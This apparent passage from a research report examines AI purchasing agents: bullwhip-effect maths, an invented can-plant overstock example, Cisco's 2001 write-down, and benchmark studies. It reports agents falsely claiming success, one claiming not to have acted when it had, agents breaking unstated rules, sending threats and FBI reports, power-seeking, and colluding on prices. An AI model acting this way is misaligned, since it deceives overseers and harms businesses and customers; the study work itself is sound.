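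The same team worked out a minimum size for the effect in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (Chen, Drezner and colleagues, 2000). Suppose a shop uses the order-up-to rule but recalculates its target every period. Its lead time is $L$ periods, and it forecasts demand by averaging the past $p$ periods. In the simplest version, the target is $L$ times that average.

Each period, the latest demand figure, $D_{t-1}$, enters the average and the oldest, $D_{t-p-1}$, leaves it. The target therefore changes by $L/p$ times the difference between them. The shop orders this change plus a replacement for what it has just sold:

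$$q_t = \left(1+\frac{L}{p}\right)D_{t-1} - \frac{L}{p}\,D_{t-p-1}$$

If demand in each period is independent and equally variable, the variance of the order is the sum of the squared coefficients times the variance of demand:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)} = \left(1+\frac{L}{p}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{L}{p}\right)^2 = 1 + \frac{2L}{p} + \frac{2L^2}{p^2}$$

With a lead time of two periods and an average over four, the ratio is $1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5$. Averaging over twenty periods lowers it to 1.22, because a single unusual period then moves the forecast less. Many shops also hold safety stock that varies with recent forecast errors, and Chen and colleagues prove that the ratio is then at least as large as the formula's value. *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure* (Michna, 2014) derives the formula as an equality by a slightly different method. A shop that never changes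 its target has no bullwhip effect, because it orders exactly what it sold.

If each company sees only the orders from the next company down the chain, the minimum ratios multiply. If every company sees what customers actually buy, the effect grows more slowly but does not disappear. With $L = 2$ and $p = 4$ at every stage, and targets without safety stock for the companies that share data, the ratios are:

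| Stage | Each company sees only the orders it receives (minimum) | Every company sees customer demand |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wholesaler | 6.25 | 5 |
| Manufacturer | 15.6 | 8.5 |

These ratios describe ordinary fluctuations, and the model assumes accurate stock records. A misreading adds a false change in demand, which the same rule then amplifies. Suppose the invented plant buys its empty cans from a supplier that has a lead time of two days and averages over four. When the plant's orders jump from 40,000 to 100,000 a day, the supplier orders

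$$1.5 \times 100{,}000 - 0.5 \times 40{,}000 = 130{,}000$$

cans' worth of metal a day for the next four days. A metal company using the same rule would start by ordering enough for 175,000. People are still drinking 40,000 cans a day, but unless the plant shares its sales figures, nobody at the metal company can distinguish the error from a successful product launch.

The correction also affects suppliers. If the plant discovers 300,000 surplus cans after five days, it can stop ordering for a week and a half-day. Once it does, the formula gives the supplier an order of minus 50,000, because the formula is based on the assumption that companies can return surplus goods at no cost. Chen and colleagues report simulations in which this assumption made little difference, but they were studying ordinary fluctuations. After a false surge, the supplier would probably have to keep the surplus metal.

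Agents built on language models add variation of their own. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which such agents played the Beer Game, a classroom simulation where a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and deliveries take about two weeks. The team ran the game 30 times with the same model, instructions and customer demand. The retailer's orders barely differed between runs, but the differences grew at each stage up to the factory and from week to week, which the team calls "agent bullwhip".

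The agents still often played the game well, and the best set-up cut average costs by up to 80% compared with teams of students. But with its default settings, GPT-5 mini averaged a cost of 3,927, with a worst run of 8,644. Even Qwen-3 4B, the most consistent of the three models in that comparison, averaged 1,585, with a worst run of 2,847. A company that judged these agents by their average cost would underestimate what a bad month could cost.

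Asking the model for each decision 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not make the orders more stable. Long and colleagues attribute this to systematic mistakes, such as overreacting to backlogs or ignoring goods already on order. An agent that ignores goods on order in effect drops the last term of the order-up-to rule, so it orders again for the same gap every week until the first delivery arrives. Copies of that agent will make the same mistake, so the most common answer will contain it too.

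*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), another experiment with language-model teams, also found a clear bullwhip effect, but orders varied much less than among human players. Agents may therefore cause smaller swings in an ordinary supply chain than people do. Neither finding shows how agents respond to a false stock count, because the basic game supplies accurate figures.

### Whether errors multiply with every step

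A common warning about agents is that 95% accuracy per step means only 36% success over 20 steps. The arithmetic is correct ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$), and it also shows that small gains in accuracy matter a great deal. The chance of completing a task without an error falls below half at the 14th step with 95% accuracy per step, at the 69th with 99%, and at the 693rd with 99.9%.

The calculation assumes that every step must be right, that each step is equally likely to be right, that errors are independent, and that nothing corrects them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts by assuming that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, but finds that language models' accuracy changes over long tasks and that they may correct their own mistakes.

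The prediction can be far too pessimistic. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a record. The team works at Postman, which sells tools for connecting software. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the individual tasks. Multiplying that rate over a chain of 20 tasks gives about 35% success, but the model passed 72.7% of those chains.

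Part of this gap comes from the grading. A chain counts as passed if the agent gets the last task right, along with any earlier results that task depends on, so some earlier mistakes don't affect the grade. Successful runs also made a median of only 14 calls to the software for 20 nominal tasks. The rest of the gap may arise because a model that copes with the early tasks in a simulated company tends to cope with the later ones. Wan and colleagues do not measure how much each explanation contributes.

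The results are less reassuring for a company that runs the same process every day, where an agent can't simply try again after sending a purchase order. Given five attempts at each task, the models passed between 85% and 92% of tasks at least once, but passed between 42% and 86% all five times.

An error can also make later errors more likely, so the 36% figure may be too optimistic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which inserting wrong outputs into a model's history reduced its later accuracy. It also cites an analysis of 2,518 runs, which found that an agent seldom noticed its own mistakes and, after making one, frequently did not get back on track. The analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a hard task can cause both the first error and the later ones.

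The paper models a run as clean, contaminated by an error or irreversibly failed. Over a long run, survival depends mainly on how often the agent detects contamination and returns to a clean state. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that treating errors as independent is a useful baseline but not an established law. It describes long runs as tending to end either well or very badly, for reasons researchers cannot yet reliably predict.

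Errors on unfamiliar input are clearly not independent. If every can carries the same new label, the system is likely to make the same mistake about most of them. Suppose the invented plant's counter works perfectly for 335 days and misses 60% of cans on the other 30. Its average daily accuracy for the year is 95%, the same figure as in the common warning. Independent errors at that rate would be spread evenly over the year and give a surplus factor of about 0.05. When the errors are concentrated in one month, the factor is 1.5 during that month. An annual average is therefore a poor guide to how much the company can lose.

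The 36% figure also leaves out cost. It estimates the chance of at least one error, but after a single error, a replenishment system can keep adding to the surplus until someone intervenes.

### Why the accounts stay quiet

The invented plant's surplus passes the three-way match, because the order, the receipt and the invoice all show 100,000 empty cans.

The match could catch the error if the faulty counter also booked the deliveries. The receipt would then show 40,000 cans against an invoice for 100,000, and the accounts department would hold the payment.

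The ledger's count of finished cans depends on which counter supplies it. If the faulty system does, the plant has used materials for 100,000 cans but recorded only 40,000, so the monthly figures should show a large production loss. If an accurate counter on the filling machine does, all 100,000 cans enter the ledger as stock. The rest of this example assumes an accurate counter.

Making a can turns one asset into another. Cash or raw materials go down, finished stock goes up, and profit does not change. The international accounting standard IAS 2 requires companies to value stock at the lower of cost and net realisable value, which is the expected selling price minus the costs of finishing and selling the goods. The American standard, ASC 330, applies the same test to most stock, but a different one to stock valued by certain older methods.

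A company has to write down a large stock of cans only when someone judges that they will sell for less than they cost. For festive cans, that may not happen until January, when shops stop ordering them. The judgement also needs a sales forecast, and if the forecast comes from the system that ordered the surplus, the valuation can repeat the original mistake. A physical count won't show what the cans will sell for, and counts may be rare, since Kang and Gershwin describe a full count at least once a year as common practice for financial reporting.

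Overproduction can raise reported profit. IAS 2 and ASC 330 require absorption costing, in which the recorded cost of each unit of stock includes a share of the factory's fixed production costs, such as rent and depreciation. When the factory makes more units than it sells, part of those costs is added to the value of stock instead of reducing the period's profit.

Suppose the plant has 600,000 dollars of fixed production cost in a period and sells 1 million cans at 1.20 dollars each. Each can costs another 30 cents in materials and energy. The table compares making 1 million cans with making 1.5 million, and assumes that the plant pays all its costs and collects all its sales revenue in cash during the period.

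| In dollars | 1 million cans made | 1.5 million cans made |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sales | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Materials and energy for cans sold | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Fixed cost per can made | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Fixed cost charged to cans sold | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| Reported profit | 300,000 | 500,000 |
| Cash generated | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| Value of unsold stock | 0 | 350,000 |

The 500,000 unsold cans each carry 40 cents of fixed cost, so 200,000 dollars of that cost moves into stock and profit rises by the same amount. The plant has also spent an extra 150,000 dollars on those cans. A manager who looks only at profit would conclude that the month went well, although cash is half what it would have been with normal production.

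If the company later finds that it can sell the cans for only 20 cents each, it has to write the stock down from 350,000 dollars to 100,000. The accounts then show a loss of 250,000 dollars after an earlier gain of 200,000, so the mistake cost 50,000 dollars over both periods, or 10 cents a can. The write-down is five times the real loss and appears in a later period than the production that caused it.

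### Cisco's write-down in 2001

Cisco, the network equipment maker, had a large inventory loss of this general kind long before companies used AI agents. In its fiscal third quarter of 2001, it took a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory. That was nearly half of the quarter's $4.73 billion in sales, eWeek reported. Cisco had reported a profit for the same quarter a year earlier.

Cisco explained in its 2001 annual report that it bought components according to demand forecasts. Because some parts had been scarce, it had also stockpiled parts with long lead times and committed to buying more. Demand then fell suddenly. When Cisco warned investors of the coming charge in April 2001, its finance chief, Larry Carter, said demand had exceeded expectations for most of 2000.

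Critics disagreed about the role of Cisco's much-praised inventory software. Techdirt's *Cisco's $2 Billion Mistake* (2002) blamed the system for letting several suppliers magnify demand at each stage, and suggested its designers should have played the Beer Game. The CFO (2001) blamed the company's inventory strategy. John Chambers, Cisco's chief executive, blamed the economy.

Cisco's own account can explain a large surplus without a software fault. Long lead times amplify forecast changes, and Chen and colleagues list expected shortages as another cause of the bullwhip effect, because buyers inflate their orders when they fear a supplier will ration goods. The software may still have added to the surplus by treating inflated orders as real demand. Techdirt makes this claim but offers no order data, so the case is better evidence of how late a surplus can reach the accounts than of a failure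 in forecasting software.

The annual report also shows that much of the problem was outside Cisco's warehouses. By the end of July 2001, Cisco had used 572 million dollars of the amount it had set aside, including 329 million to settle purchase commitments and 105 million for scrapped stock. Even an accurate warehouse count would not include commitments for goods that had not arrived.

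## Controlled tests: do agents report their own errors?

The accounts may take months to show a surplus, but the agent that places the orders can read the records from the first day. If it reported its own mistakes, the business could detect them within minutes. Researchers can test whether agents do this in simulated workplaces, where they know what the records should contain at the end of a task and can compare them with the agent's report.

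### Success claims that the records contradict

A false success is an agent's claim that a task is done when the system's state shows it is not. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for such claims in two collections of published test runs.

One collection contains 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. The runs cover eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each run, a program compares the final state of the system, such as whether a booking was cancelled, with the state a correct run would have produced. A run fails if the two differ, whatever the agent told the customer. Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by the agent's last message. Wording such as "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, and "I cannot" as an honest failure. Messages with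 both kinds of wording, or neither, counted as ambiguous. In a check of 200 labels, 91.5% matched human judgment.

The other collection comes from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps for shopping, payments and email. Its agents write "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Advani excluded runs that ended without a status, as well as two of the four agent designs, because those two wrote "success" every time they finished. This left 1,879 failed runs from four older models, including GPT-4o.

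| Setting | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, share of failed runs | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| AppWorld, runs with a status | 2,468 | 1,879 | 75.8% | 58% |

Advani reports the rates as shares of failed runs. The last column uses the paper's counts to show them as shares of all runs, which is closer to what a company would experience. In retail, agents made a false claim after nearly half of the failed runs, or about one in ten of all runs. A manager who reads the agent's reports also needs to know what share of its success reports are false. In AppWorld, 1,425 of 2,014 success reports (71%) were false.

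Part of the gap between the two collections comes from how they were counted. AppWorld's status field has only two values, while about a fifth of the tau2-bench failures were ambiguous. Excluding those raises the tau2-bench rate to about 54% in airline tasks and 63% in retail. The AppWorld models also failed about three-quarters of the tasks on which they reported a result, so they had far more opportunities to make a false claim.

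Advani suggests that the telecom rate is low because the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently and is likely to object to a false claim. Telecom is the only such "dual-control" setting in tau2-bench. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. The explanation remains a hypothesis because it rests on one setting with 15 false successes, and other differences between telecom and the other tasks may matter more.

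The share of failures that agents reported as successes also varied by model, at 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which was trained to reason at length before answering. Qwen3-Max-Thinking often reasoned that an action should have worked without checking whether it had. In AppWorld, false claims were most common on the easiest tasks, at 88% of failures, compared with 70% on the hardest. A company therefore can't assume that an agent given only simple jobs will report its failures more accurately.

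### Spotting a false claim from the transcript

If an agent's own report is unreliable, a company might ask another language model to read the transcript and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tried five such judges with five kinds of prompt. On tau2-bench, none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and giving them the full task specification did not help. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence that the work was done.

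A much simpler detector did better. It counts words and word pairs, gives more weight to those that are rare in other runs, and learns which combinations are associated with false success. It scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. On AppWorld, a version that counted software calls instead of words scored 0.95, compared with 0.54 for the best judge.

The AppWorld result is of limited use to a company because the test includes no successful runs. The test separates false successes from honest failures, which the status field already does, but a company needs to know which of the runs marked "success" really succeeded.

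The tau2-bench test compares false with true successes, but Advani chose the false ones by their confident wording and applied no such filter to the true ones. The detector could therefore have learned to recognize that wording instead of false success. Removing the 30 most informative terms barely changed the result, and removing the closing message also had little effect, so the filter is less likely to be the whole explanation.

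Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs for review, the detector finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge, because the published precision figures imply that about 45% of its test runs were false successes, against about 7% of the detector's. At a rate of 45%, even a perfect judge would find only about 22% of the false successes by flagging a tenth of the runs. The AUROC figures are better evidence because they don't depend on how common false successes are.

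Half of the runs the detector flagged were false alarms. Its AUROC fell to about 0.69 or less when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail, or the reverse. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, the simplest version recovered to 0.83. A purchasing department would therefore need to collect known failures of its own agent before it could use such a detector.

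### When a tool returns wrong data

In Advani's runs, the agent misreported its own work. The can case probably began with a bad input, and a different kind of experiment can imitate that. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials in which agents used software tools for jobs such as booking travel and trading shares. Most trials included one deliberate fault. The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each with and without extended reasoning.

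Three of the faults produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. A fourth altered the result without any message, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. A language model then judged from the agent's next words whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported one in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly. At these rates, if 10 of every 1,000 results were wrong, the agent would flag about 6 of the wrong ones and 265 of the right ones. At 50 dollars per human check, as in the earlier example, the plant would pay about 13,600 dollars to catch six errors. The true false-alarm rate may be lower, because the judging model agreed with a human coder only 86% of the time.

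Renaming the parameter resembles a supplier changing its file format. Agents reacted in 91.2% of trials because the tool rejected the call. If the tool had accepted the new format and put the wrong column in the price field, the fault would have been silent. Whether an agent reports a format change may therefore depend less on the agent than on whether ordinary software validates the file first.

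The faults in Kraishan's test occurred once and then disappeared, but a supplier that switches units usually keeps using the new ones. Tao and Yin (2026) studied both temporary and lasting faults in *When Tools Silently Lie*. Their agents answered questions about small tables of sales, stock and other business data. A program between the agents and their tools introduced errors into some of the results, such as wrong units, swapped labels and exchanged column meanings. The original tables stayed correct, so an agent that checked them could recover. With an OpenAI model in three agent frameworks, the success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points.

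Running a task again helped when the error occurred only once. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 89% of the tasks correctly in one attempt, and all of them when the researchers ran each task twice and kept the second answer. When they instead told the model to verify its first answer on the second run, it got only 90% right, perhaps because the first answer influenced the second.

A separate experiment on public data varied the data available to the second attempt. The second attempt was right 48 times out of 48 with correct data, and 0 times out of 48 when the relevant data stayed wrong. A retry can fix a temporary glitch, but retrying with the same camera doesn't help if that camera misreads every festive label.

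### When the request leaves something out

An agent can also lack a fact that only a person knows, such as the company's order for a holiday design. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks. In each version, the goal, the context or a rule was either ambiguous or missing. Five models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, attempted the tasks in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), for a total of 20,160 runs.

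| Information given | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rule missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The missing rule is the most worrying case for a business. Agents finished the work as often as they did with full information, but almost always broke the unstated rule, for example by opening a restricted data source. Someone who checked only whether the task was finished would see no sign of a problem.

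These scores partly reflect the test's design. Huang and colleagues graded agents against a rule that the request did not mention, and nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that rightly stopped to ask was marked as not finishing. The asking rate is better evidence of caution. Agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete tasks in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. The harness affected the asking rate more than the model did, so a company may be able to change how often its agent asks without changing the model.

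Another test gave agents underspecified office tasks in a simulated company and a tool for asking the user questions. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, by which point a purchasing agent might already have placed the order.

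A test that counts how often an agent asks questions rewards one that asks about everything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task differs by a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail or two conflicting records, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

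The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should not. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with 28% of pairs right. Agents were no more careful when their actions would change records than when they only had to write a report.

In tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failing agents carried on after receiving a result that showed it, so most of these failures did not come from a lack of information. In 2.6% of all runs where the agent should have abstained, it took the action and then claimed that it had not, so a log of refusals would record those runs as safe.

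### Whether newer models and simple instructions help

Some newer models abstain better, but progress is uneven. Liu and colleagues found that the share of correct abstentions rose by 13 percentage points across generations of Claude and by 22 across generations of Gemini. Later versions of GPT-5 and DeepSeek were better than earlier ones at completing tasks but worse at abstaining. This could happen if developers select models using tests that give no credit for abstaining.

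In Kraishan's trials, agents with extended reasoning treated a fault as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions of the same models, although they changed their next action more often. The two groups recovered about equally well.

Simple instructions to check for errors have a mixed record. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. They detected 60.6% of silent faults without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Kraishan notes that a short warning helped in an earlier study, where models judged a single result and did not have a longer task to finish. In Tao and Yin's test, a second run combined with a checklist covering units, labels and column meanings raised success from 89% to 97%, but a second run alone did slightly better. Neither experiment suggests that a purchasing manager can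 rely on adding "check your work" to the prompt.

### What asking costs

A company could instruct agents that rarely ask when they should to ask more, but each question takes a person's time, and staff who receive too many will probably start approving requests without reading them. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measured this burden with eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, in simulated customer service and shopping, where customers revealed their preferences only when asked.

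Each question counted as one unit of the customer's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable, for example because the agent could have looked up the answer. Without a limit, agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limiting them to between one and three reduced the attention used by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task score. Models that asked more often did not reliably benefit more. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit of attention as any other model.

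The right limit depends on what a mistake costs. The task score gives every failed session in a domain the same weight, but a plant with the costs in the earlier example should accept many avoidable questions to prevent one bad run. A limit of three that suits a shopping assistant could be a poor choice for a production scheduler.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, deal with purchasing directly. In their model, one manager oversees several agents, each handling a purchase with a missing requirement, such as the longest acceptable lead time. An agent can search old orders for the answer or ask the manager, who answers one question at a time. Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is in the records and $\alpha$ the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

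$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

With $p$ and $\alpha$ both at 0.5, this chance is 25% for the first search, 17% for the second and 10% for the third, so searching soon stops being worth the time. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, since it can do that work while waiting for the manager's answer. Because the agents share one manager, Wang and colleagues let a central policy decide which agent asks and when. In 864 simulated cases, this policy cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules.

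The policy for scheduling questions can help only if the agent has identified which fact is missing. In the can case, the system may have had no sign that anything was missing.

### The missing before-and-after test

None of these experiments tests an agent on a process that worked during validation and then changed. Advani measured failure on ordinary tasks. Tao and Yin altered the data on its way to the agent, but the original tables stayed correct, so the right response was to recover the old answer. When a supplier changes its units, however, the new file is correct and the agent has to interpret it differently. The tests also rarely cover purchasing and almost never cover production. Wang and colleagues include purchasing tasks, but they study when to ask about a known gap.

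An experiment could fill this gap by borrowing the paired design of Liu and colleagues. The researchers would first validate an agent on a routine job, such as ordering 40,000 cans a day from a supplier's price file. They would then run the same agent, with the same instructions, on versions of the file that differ in one respect. For example, a "unit" might be a single can in the original file and a tray of 24 in the changed one. An agent that still ordered 40,000 units would then be ordering 960,000 cans.

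| Version of the file | What the agent can see | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The usual file | Order 40,000 units |
| Harmless change | Columns in a new order, same meanings | Order 40,000 units |
| Change with an error message | The import program rejects a renamed column | Report the error |
| Silent change with a clue | "Unit" now means a tray, and the price is 2.40 dollars | Ask, or confirm the tray size before ordering |
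| Silent change without a clue | "Unit" now means a tray, but the file shows no price | None that the file alone could prompt |

Without the harmless change, an agent that objects to every new file would get a perfect score. The version without a clue shows how many errors only an outside check could catch, and researchers should not count those errors against the agent. A similar test could use labels. A camera would return a familiar fault code for a new holiday design, and a marketing calendar that the agent can open would list the design.

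The main score would be how much more often the agent flags a harmful change than a harmless one:

$$\text{useful flagging} = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmful change}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmless change})$$

The change should persist for many simulated days, so that the researchers can also count the wrong orders the agent places before it first flags a problem. A simulated manager should answer the agent's questions, so that the researchers can see whether it uses the answers. The researchers should also compare the agent's daily reports with the state of the simulated warehouse, as Advani compared closing messages with the final state of the system.

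The experiment would need only about 35 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, if the two flagging rates differed as much as Kraishan's rates for silent faults and no fault (58.8% and 26.8%). Repeated runs of one task are not fully independent, so the researchers would need to use several products, suppliers and kinds of change. A company could run a small experiment of this kind on a copy of its own ordering system before letting an agent place real orders.

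## Trials in which agents run a business

The controlled tests end when the agent finishes a task, so they can't show how an early mistake affects later decisions. Other researchers have put an agent in charge of a small business, simulated or real, for weeks or months. Because they log what the agent does, they can trace how a wrong decision affects the cash balance.

### A simulated vending machine

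Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, published one of the first trials of this kind. *Vending-Bench* had language models run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds suppliers by web search and orders from them by email, and another language model writes the suppliers' replies. A second agent acts as an on-site worker who fills the machine, collects the cash and sets the prices. A formula calculates daily sales from the prices, product range, weekday, season and weather.

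Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The score was final net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock valued at its purchase price.

| Player | Average net worth, dollars | Worst run, dollars | Average units sold | Fewest units sold in a run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,218 | 476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 907 | 369 | 831 | 0 |
| One person, one run | 844 | 844 | 344 | 344 |
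| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 594 | 439 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 335 | 266 | 258 | 108 |

The best model earned far more on average than the person, but in at least one of its five runs it sold nothing. The person played only once, so the results don't show how much a human's score would vary. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

The failed runs usually began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's confirmation email, although they could arrive later that day. It told the second agent to fill the machine, and the second agent reported that the goods weren't there. Checking again in the afternoon would have solved the problem.

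In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked for a support team that didn't exist and then announced that it had closed the business. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and then sent the supplier a long series of legal threats. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote about 1,300 messages that described using its tools instead of using them.

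These failures were not silent, because the second agent reported an error and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent alarms widely, including to an imaginary executive team. The agent had the wrong explanation for the error, and nobody in the simulation could correct it. In a real company, one of those emails would probably have reached a manager within a day.

The run with the highest net worth contains a better example of silent failure. When the machine ran low, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered new products instead of restocking from storage, so stock piled up. The score counted that stock at its purchase price, so the surplus did not lower the score, as with the surplus cans in the invented plant's ledger. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more than the original 500 dollars in cash, and it was not this run.

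Backlund and Petersson also checked whether the agents failed because their working memory had filled up. Across nine models, there was almost no correlation (0.17) between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped. GPT-4o mini did worse when they gave it a larger memory.

### Higher scores and different failures

Andon Labs has since released a harder version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the cash balance alone, so an agent gains nothing from stock it can't sell.

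Claude Opus 5 led the ranking in late July 2026, with an average of 11,182 dollars over five runs, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. The starting balance was 500 dollars. The result is much better than anything the 2025 models managed, although the two versions are scored differently. It is only about 18% of the 63,000 dollars that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could earn, and no person has shown that they can reach that figure.

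Progress has also been uneven. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (May 2026) described that model as much worse at the task than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. A post relayed by Backlist, a daily selection of posts from X, gives poor resistance to hostile agents as one of the reasons. A company that upgrades the model behind its purchasing agent therefore can't assume the new version will buy as well as the old one.

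Andon Labs now mostly describes failures of conduct. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in several Claude models. Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models, but Fable 5 was a step back. In a competitive version of the test, three models ran rival vending machines and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began coordinating prices, and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol won that round with about $7,400, followed by Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

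Price-fixing can be a silent failure because it triggers no error and raises the cash balance. A manager who watches the accounts would mistake it for good work until a regulator or a customer complained.

Neither the scores nor these descriptions show whether newer models still misread delivery dates. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of agents that run vending machines, notes more generally that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. It lists several recent simulations of online shops and supermarkets. One of them, Business Arena, tries to trace each gain or loss to the action that caused it, as a company would need to do after a bad quarter.

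### Agents in the Beer Game

Unlike the vending machine, the Beer Game described earlier has someone further up the supply chain who reacts to orders. Its standard version also includes a change in demand that players don't know about in advance. Customers buy four units a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

Long and colleagues ran each set-up 30 times over 25 simulated weeks. They compared the agents with 12 groups of students, more than 100 people, who had played under the same conditions. With no special preparation, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students' and Qwen-3 4B's were 77% lower. Older models' costs were roughly twice the students', and two models broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

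Long and colleagues cite earlier studies in which experienced managers did about as well as students, which suggests that students are not an unusually easy group to beat. A bigger limitation is that they compare the agents mainly with people, while a company that installs a purchasing agent will often be replacing a replenishment rule. One such rule, the order-up-to rule, always counts goods already on order, which these agents sometimes fail to do. An agent could therefore beat every student team and still do worse than the software it replaced.

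The differences between runs described earlier also appeared when Long and colleagues held customer demand at four units a week, so the agents can produce these differences without any change in demand. Two remedies worked well on Qwen-3 4B. Long and colleagues either limited each agent's total spending to twice total customer demand or gave the model extra training on simulated supply chains, where it learned from the costs its own orders caused. The figures for the spending limit below are calculated from the reported reductions.

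| Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No changes | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The spending limit is attractive for unfamiliar input because it works without the agent understanding that input. It reduced average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, the table shows a saving of 22%, but another comparison in the same paper gives 3%. However, the researchers set the limit knowing what total demand would be. A real company has to estimate demand, and if its estimate is too low, the limit will block orders that customers want.

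Extra training produced the most encouraging result in these trials for handling unfamiliar conditions. During training, weekly demand varied at random around a steady average, so the model had no exposure to a sudden, lasting jump. In the test, demand doubled in the fifth week, but extra training still cut average costs by 40% and halved the cost of the worst run.

This result supports only limited conclusions. The Beer Game has been a teaching exercise since the 1960s, so the original model's pretraining data may well have described the jump in demand. A unit of beer also meant the same thing in week 25 as in week 1, so the trained agents only had to cope with a familiar number getting larger, which is easier than coping with a number whose meaning has changed. The training also depended on sharing cost information. When each agent learned only from its own costs, the results were worse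 than with no training.

It is less clear how much information the agents should have when they play. Telling all of them the current week's customer demand lowered costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but the more advanced models then did worse than with the current figure alone. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* reports more positive results from sharing information openly, which improved coordination between agents that otherwise ordered short-sightedly and in their own interest. A company would have to test how much information helps its own model.

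### Project Vend: a real shop in an office

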